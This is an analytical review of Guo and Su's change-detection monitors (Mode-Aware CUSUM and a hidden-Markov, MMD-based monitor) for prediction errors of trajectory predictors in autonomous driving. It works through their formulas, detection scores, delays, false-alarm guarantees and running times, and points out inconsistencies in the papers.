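In *Dynamic Aware*, Guo and Su fitted a mixture of two normal distributions, which they call error modes, to the errors of GRIP++ and FQA on ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes. The high-error mode accounts for 56% of GRIP++'s errors on ApolloScape but only 21% of FQA's, so whether traffic counts as hard depends partly on the predictor.

The paper describes highway errors as mostly low, with occasional periods of high error that probably come from lane changes and merges. In city traffic, the low-error and high-error modes alternate more often. The paper's fit does not quite match this description, because the high-error mode accounts for 57% of FQA's errors on the NGSIM highways.

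Long stretches of hard traffic can mislead the plain test. Suppose easy traffic makes up 90% of the training data and has an average error of 0.5 metres, while hard traffic makes up 10% and averages 3 metres. A shift would raise the average to 4 metres. All three distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. For an ordinary error of 3 metres in hard traffic, the plain test adds

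$$\ln\frac{g(3)}{0.9\,f_{\text{easy}}(3)+0.1\,f_{\text{hard}}(3)}\approx\ln\frac{g(3)}{f_{\text{hard}}(3)}+\ln 10=-2+2.3=+0.3$$

The sum rises although nothing is wrong, because the test treats 3-metre errors as rare. The rise is harmless if easy traffic soon returns, since an error of 0.5 metres lowers the sum by about 24. But if the car spends a minute at a busy junction, the sum will probably reach a threshold of 7 and cause a false alarm. A higher threshold would prevent this but slow detection everywhere.

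### Five errors through Mode-Aware CUSUM

Mode-Aware CUSUM first classifies which mode the car is in. By default, it uses only the newest error e. It multiplies each mode's share of the training data by that mode's density f at e, and picks the mode with the highest product. In the example, the chosen mode changes at an error of just under 2 metres.

It then updates the sum S of that mode and leaves the other one alone:

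$$S_m\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;S_m+\ln\frac{g(e)}{f_m(e)}-k_m\right),\qquad k_m=\frac{r_m\sigma_m}{2}$$

Here σ is the spread of recent errors in that mode, and r is a setting that engineers choose for each mode. The deduction k makes the sum rise more slowly when errors fluctuate a lot. The same two numbers also adapt the alarm threshold θ:

$$\theta_m\leftarrow\lambda\,\frac{2}{(r_m\sigma_m)^2}\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_m$$

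Engineers choose α, the tolerated rate of false alarms, β, the tolerated rate of missed shifts, and λ, which controls how fast the threshold moves. In an invented example, r = 2, α = 5%, β = 10% and λ = 0.5 in both modes, and the spread stays at 0.5 metres. The deduction is then 0.5. Each threshold starts at 8 and moves halfway towards 5.8 whenever its mode is active. The shift begins at step 3.

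| Step | Error (m) | Inferred mode | Change | Sum for that mode | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Low | −23.6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 | High | −0.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4.3 | High | +2.7 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | High | +1.5 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | High | +2.3 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The test raises the alarm at step 5, on the third shifted error. The 3.4-metre error at step 2 leaves the sum at zero because the test compares it with errors in other hard traffic. The plain test would have added 1.9 to the sum.

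Inferring the mode from the error can cause the test to miss a shift. If a shift makes an easy road as hard to predict as a busy junction, errors there rise from 0.5 to about 3 metres. The test then classifies the road as hard traffic and does not flag the shift. A sign of the mode that did not depend on the error would help, but Guo and Su could not find one. In the drives they plot, the mode changed while the number of road users, their speeds and the map view stayed much the same.

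The test also needs g, the distribution of the shifted errors. Guo and Su suggest estimating it from incident logs, expert knowledge or simulations, and acknowledge that full information will often be unavailable. Their main results assume that g is known.

### Detection scores and the mixture's retest

Guo and Su compared their test with plain CUSUM and with a Gaussian mixture on latent features, the OOD score from Wiederer and colleagues. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates.

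| Detector | AUROC, GRIP++ | AUROC, FQA | AUPR, GRIP++ | AUPR, FQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 78.2% | 80.5% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Plain CUSUM | 87.1% | 88.9% | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 93.4% | 94.8% | 0.111 | 0.195 |

Mode-Aware CUSUM has the best scores in every column, but most of its alarms would still be false. An AUPR of 0.111 means about one alarm in nine is correct on average, and 0.195 means about one in five. These values are low because OOD cases are rare. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD cases, and a simple likelihood score with an AUROC near 50% reached only 0.008 and 0.018. OOD cases therefore probably make up about 1% to 2% of the data, which is closer to real driving than a test set that is half OOD.

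The comparison with the mixture is uneven because CUSUM accumulates evidence over many steps, while the mixture scores each scene separately. If the mixture's scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging four of them would raise its AUROC on GRIP++ from 78% to 94%, about the same as Mode-Aware CUSUM. Consecutive scenes are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Averaging would still take little computation and would not require waiting for the true path, but the comparison leaves it out.

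The mixture's 78% to 81% is also far above the 56.8% that Wiederer and colleagues measured on *Shifts*, where reaching 93% would require averaging nearly 80 independent scores. One likely reason for the gap is the kind of shift, since *Dynamic Aware* concentrates on small deviations in how a vehicle moves, while *Shifts* labels scenes by city. The mixture's performance therefore depends on the test setting, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the shift because the predictors and datasets also differ.

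### Delays and false alarms

The 2026 revision of *Dynamic Aware* reports that Mode-Aware CUSUM shortens the delay of plain CUSUM by 4.1% to 40.1%, depending on the test conditions. Guo and Su's figure of 14.6% for the condition where the mode is redrawn at every step is wrong, because the delays in their table give an improvement of 6.5%.

Even a 6.5% gain is more than should be theoretically possible in that case. If the mode at each step is independent of the one before, the errors are also independent and all follow the same mixture. Under these conditions, plain CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its false-alarm rate. Another test can appear faster only if plain CUSUM used inexact densities, the false-alarm rates differed, the measured delay was not the worst case, or the difference arose by chance. Larger gains are more plausible when modes persist, because plain CUSUM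 ignores the dependence between successive errors.

The original 2025 version gives further reason for caution. Its table shows delay cuts of 34% to 38% in four kinds of traffic, but its text gives 10% to 87% for the same four. The table also lists false-alarm rates of 0.12 to 0.15 for Mode-Aware CUSUM, which by the paper's definition means a false alarm every seven or eight steps.

The revision puts the mean time to a false alarm at about 3,000 steps, which is 25 minutes at two steps per second and only five minutes at ten. The true mean could be longer, because the test runs last 3,000 steps. If a run without a false alarm counts as 3,000, the average cannot exceed that.

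### Running time against ensembles and dropout

Guo and Su report the following running times.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 38.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4 ms |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 5.1 ms |
| Plain CUSUM | 4.3 ms |

Mode-Aware CUSUM takes about an eighth as long as the ensemble. The timing table omits the hardware, the ensemble size, the number of dropout runs and the time for a single forecast, so it is unclear what the 4.3 ms for plain CUSUM includes.

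If the ensemble ran five models in sequence, each forecast took about 7.7 ms, so CUSUM's 4.3 ms cannot include one. The comparison would then be unfair, because CUSUM also needs a forecast to check. If the ensemble ran ten models, each forecast took about 3.9 ms, and the 4.3 ms could include one. Guo and Su's later paper supports this second reading, because it reports that a CUSUM step takes under 0.01 ms. Nearly all of the 4.3 ms would then be spent on the forecast, which the car needs anyway.

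The saving is real under either reading, but all four methods fit easily into the 200 ms between updates in Yandex's perception system.

### A monitor based on a hidden Markov model

Mode-Aware CUSUM requires the distribution of shifted errors and has no formal guarantee for traffic whose modes persist. Guo and Su addressed both weaknesses in March 2026. They describe normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and each mode has its own error distribution. A model with two modes fitted the errors best on all three datasets.

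It is unclear how long the modes last, because the paper contradicts itself. It lists a probability of 0.87 to 0.91 for roundabouts, intersections without signals and areas with many pedestrians. The table defines this as the probability of staying in the same mode, so a mode would last about eight to eleven steps. But the text treats high values as frequent switching, in which case a mode would last barely more than one step and tracking it would do little to improve a monitor.

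The monitor itself never infers the mode. Its procedure comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, who developed it for faults in power systems. It has four stages:

1. Engineers collect pairs of consecutive errors from familiar traffic as a reference.
2. On the road, the monitor gathers a block of 50 errors and forms the 49 pairs of neighbours within it.
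3. It computes the distance D between the block's pairs and the reference pairs.
4. It subtracts a fixed offset ζ from D and adds the result to a running sum with an alarm threshold b, as in CUSUM.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$D^2=\overline{k(\text{block},\text{block})}+\overline{k(\text{ref},\text{ref})}-2\,\overline{k(\text{block},\text{ref})}$$

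Each bar denotes an average over all combinations. If the block and the reference have the same distribution, the three averages match and D is zero.

Pairs matter because a shift may change the order of errors without changing their sizes. Suppose the reference contains the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 3) in equal numbers, because each mode lasts for a while. After a shift, the modes alternate at every step, and the pairs are (0.5, 3) and (3, 0.5). Half of the errors are still 0.5 metres and half 3 metres, so a test on single errors would find no change. With Guo and Su's similarity function, the distance between the two sets of pairs is about 0.99, close to its maximum in this example.

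Because D measures any difference, the monitor can also raise an alarm when errors become smaller. A car that leaves the city for an empty road may produce 50 low errors in a row, which differ from a reference that mixes both modes.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues proved that the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For their version of the monitor, Guo and Su state the two limits as

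$$\text{delay}\le\frac{m\,b}{(\sqrt d-\sqrt a)^2}+\frac{m\sqrt d}{\sqrt d-\sqrt a},\qquad \text{time to false alarm}\ge m\,e^{qb}$$

Here m is the block length, d is the distance between shifted and normal pairs minus the offset, and q is a positive constant. The term a is included because a short block never matches the reference exactly. The proof also assumes that both modes keep recurring and that normal and shifted traffic each settle into a stable long-run pattern.

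The false-alarm proof does not cover the settings used for driving. For a block of 50 errors, a is at least √(2/49), or 0.20, and it grows when modes change slowly. The proof requires an offset of more than 2a, which is at least 0.40, but Guo and Su use 0.05. The required offset is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues use a second sample as the reference. Even if a precisely known reference halved the required offset, an offset of 0.05 would need blocks of more than 800 errors, or 80 seconds at ten steps per second.

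Another problem is that Guo and Su set the offset to the average distance measured in familiar traffic. This gives the sum no tendency to rise or fall in such traffic, although they write that it makes the sum tend to fall. Random fluctuations would then carry the sum to the threshold much sooner than if it did tend to fall, and the time to a false alarm would grow roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. A slightly larger offset would fix this but slow down detection.

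A monitor can still work with settings that its proof does not cover. Zhang and colleagues also used smaller offsets than their proof requires. In a simulated power grid, they detected a change in the average disturbance after 5.8 steps, with one false alarm per 13,800 steps. Detection took about 50 steps when only the spread of the disturbance changed. But engineers who use such offsets have to measure the false-alarm rate on long recordings, because they cannot get it from the theorem.

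### Results on three driving datasets

Guo and Su tested the monitor on slightly altered tracks. The table shows the AUROC with GRIP++.

| Detector | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Plain CUSUM with mixtures | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Hidden-Markov monitor | 93% | 89% | 84% |

The hidden-Markov monitor is 5 to 7 points ahead of Mode-Aware CUSUM. All the methods do worst in the dense traffic of ApolloScape, where the new monitor has a false positive rate of 39% when set to catch 95% of OOD cases. Guo and Su ran every method on the prediction errors alone, without the predictor's features, so the mixture in this table is not a second test of Wiederer and colleagues' module.

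The monitor also coped better with extreme errors. When Guo and Su replaced normally distributed errors with a distribution that has many more outliers, its delay rose from 17.5 to 20.7 steps, or 18%. Mode-Aware CUSUM's delay rose by 28%, from 26.9 to 34.4 steps. (The text gives the new monitor's increase as 9%, which does not match these delays.)

For unknown shifts, the hidden-Markov monitor had no advantage over plain CUSUM, a much simpler test. The hidden-Markov monitor took 16.7 steps, and the version of CUSUM that assumes a fixed rise in errors took 16.4. Engineers who can name the smallest rise worth detecting may therefore not need the block comparison. It should have an advantage when a shift changes the spread or order of errors, but the driving experiments do not isolate such a case.

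These delays seem too short for the procedure. If shifts start at random points, a monitor that checks its sum once every 50 errors should take 25 steps on average just to reach the end of a block. The paper mentions a sliding window in its note on running time, which would allow a check after every error and could explain the short delays, but the proof is for separate blocks.

The false-alarm rates that correspond to the delays are also unclear. Guo and Su give the mean time to a false alarm as "≈ 2" for the test with outliers and "≈ 1" for the test with unknown shifts. If these are base-ten logarithms, the mean times are 100 and 10 steps, or ten seconds and one second at ten steps per second. A monitor with so many false alarms would be unusable in a car, and a higher threshold would lengthen the delays.

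With separate blocks, the time between checks depends on how often the car computes an error. A block of 50 errors takes five seconds at the ten steps per second that Guo and Su assume. At two steps per second it takes 25 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 350 metres. The wait for the true path adds to this delay.
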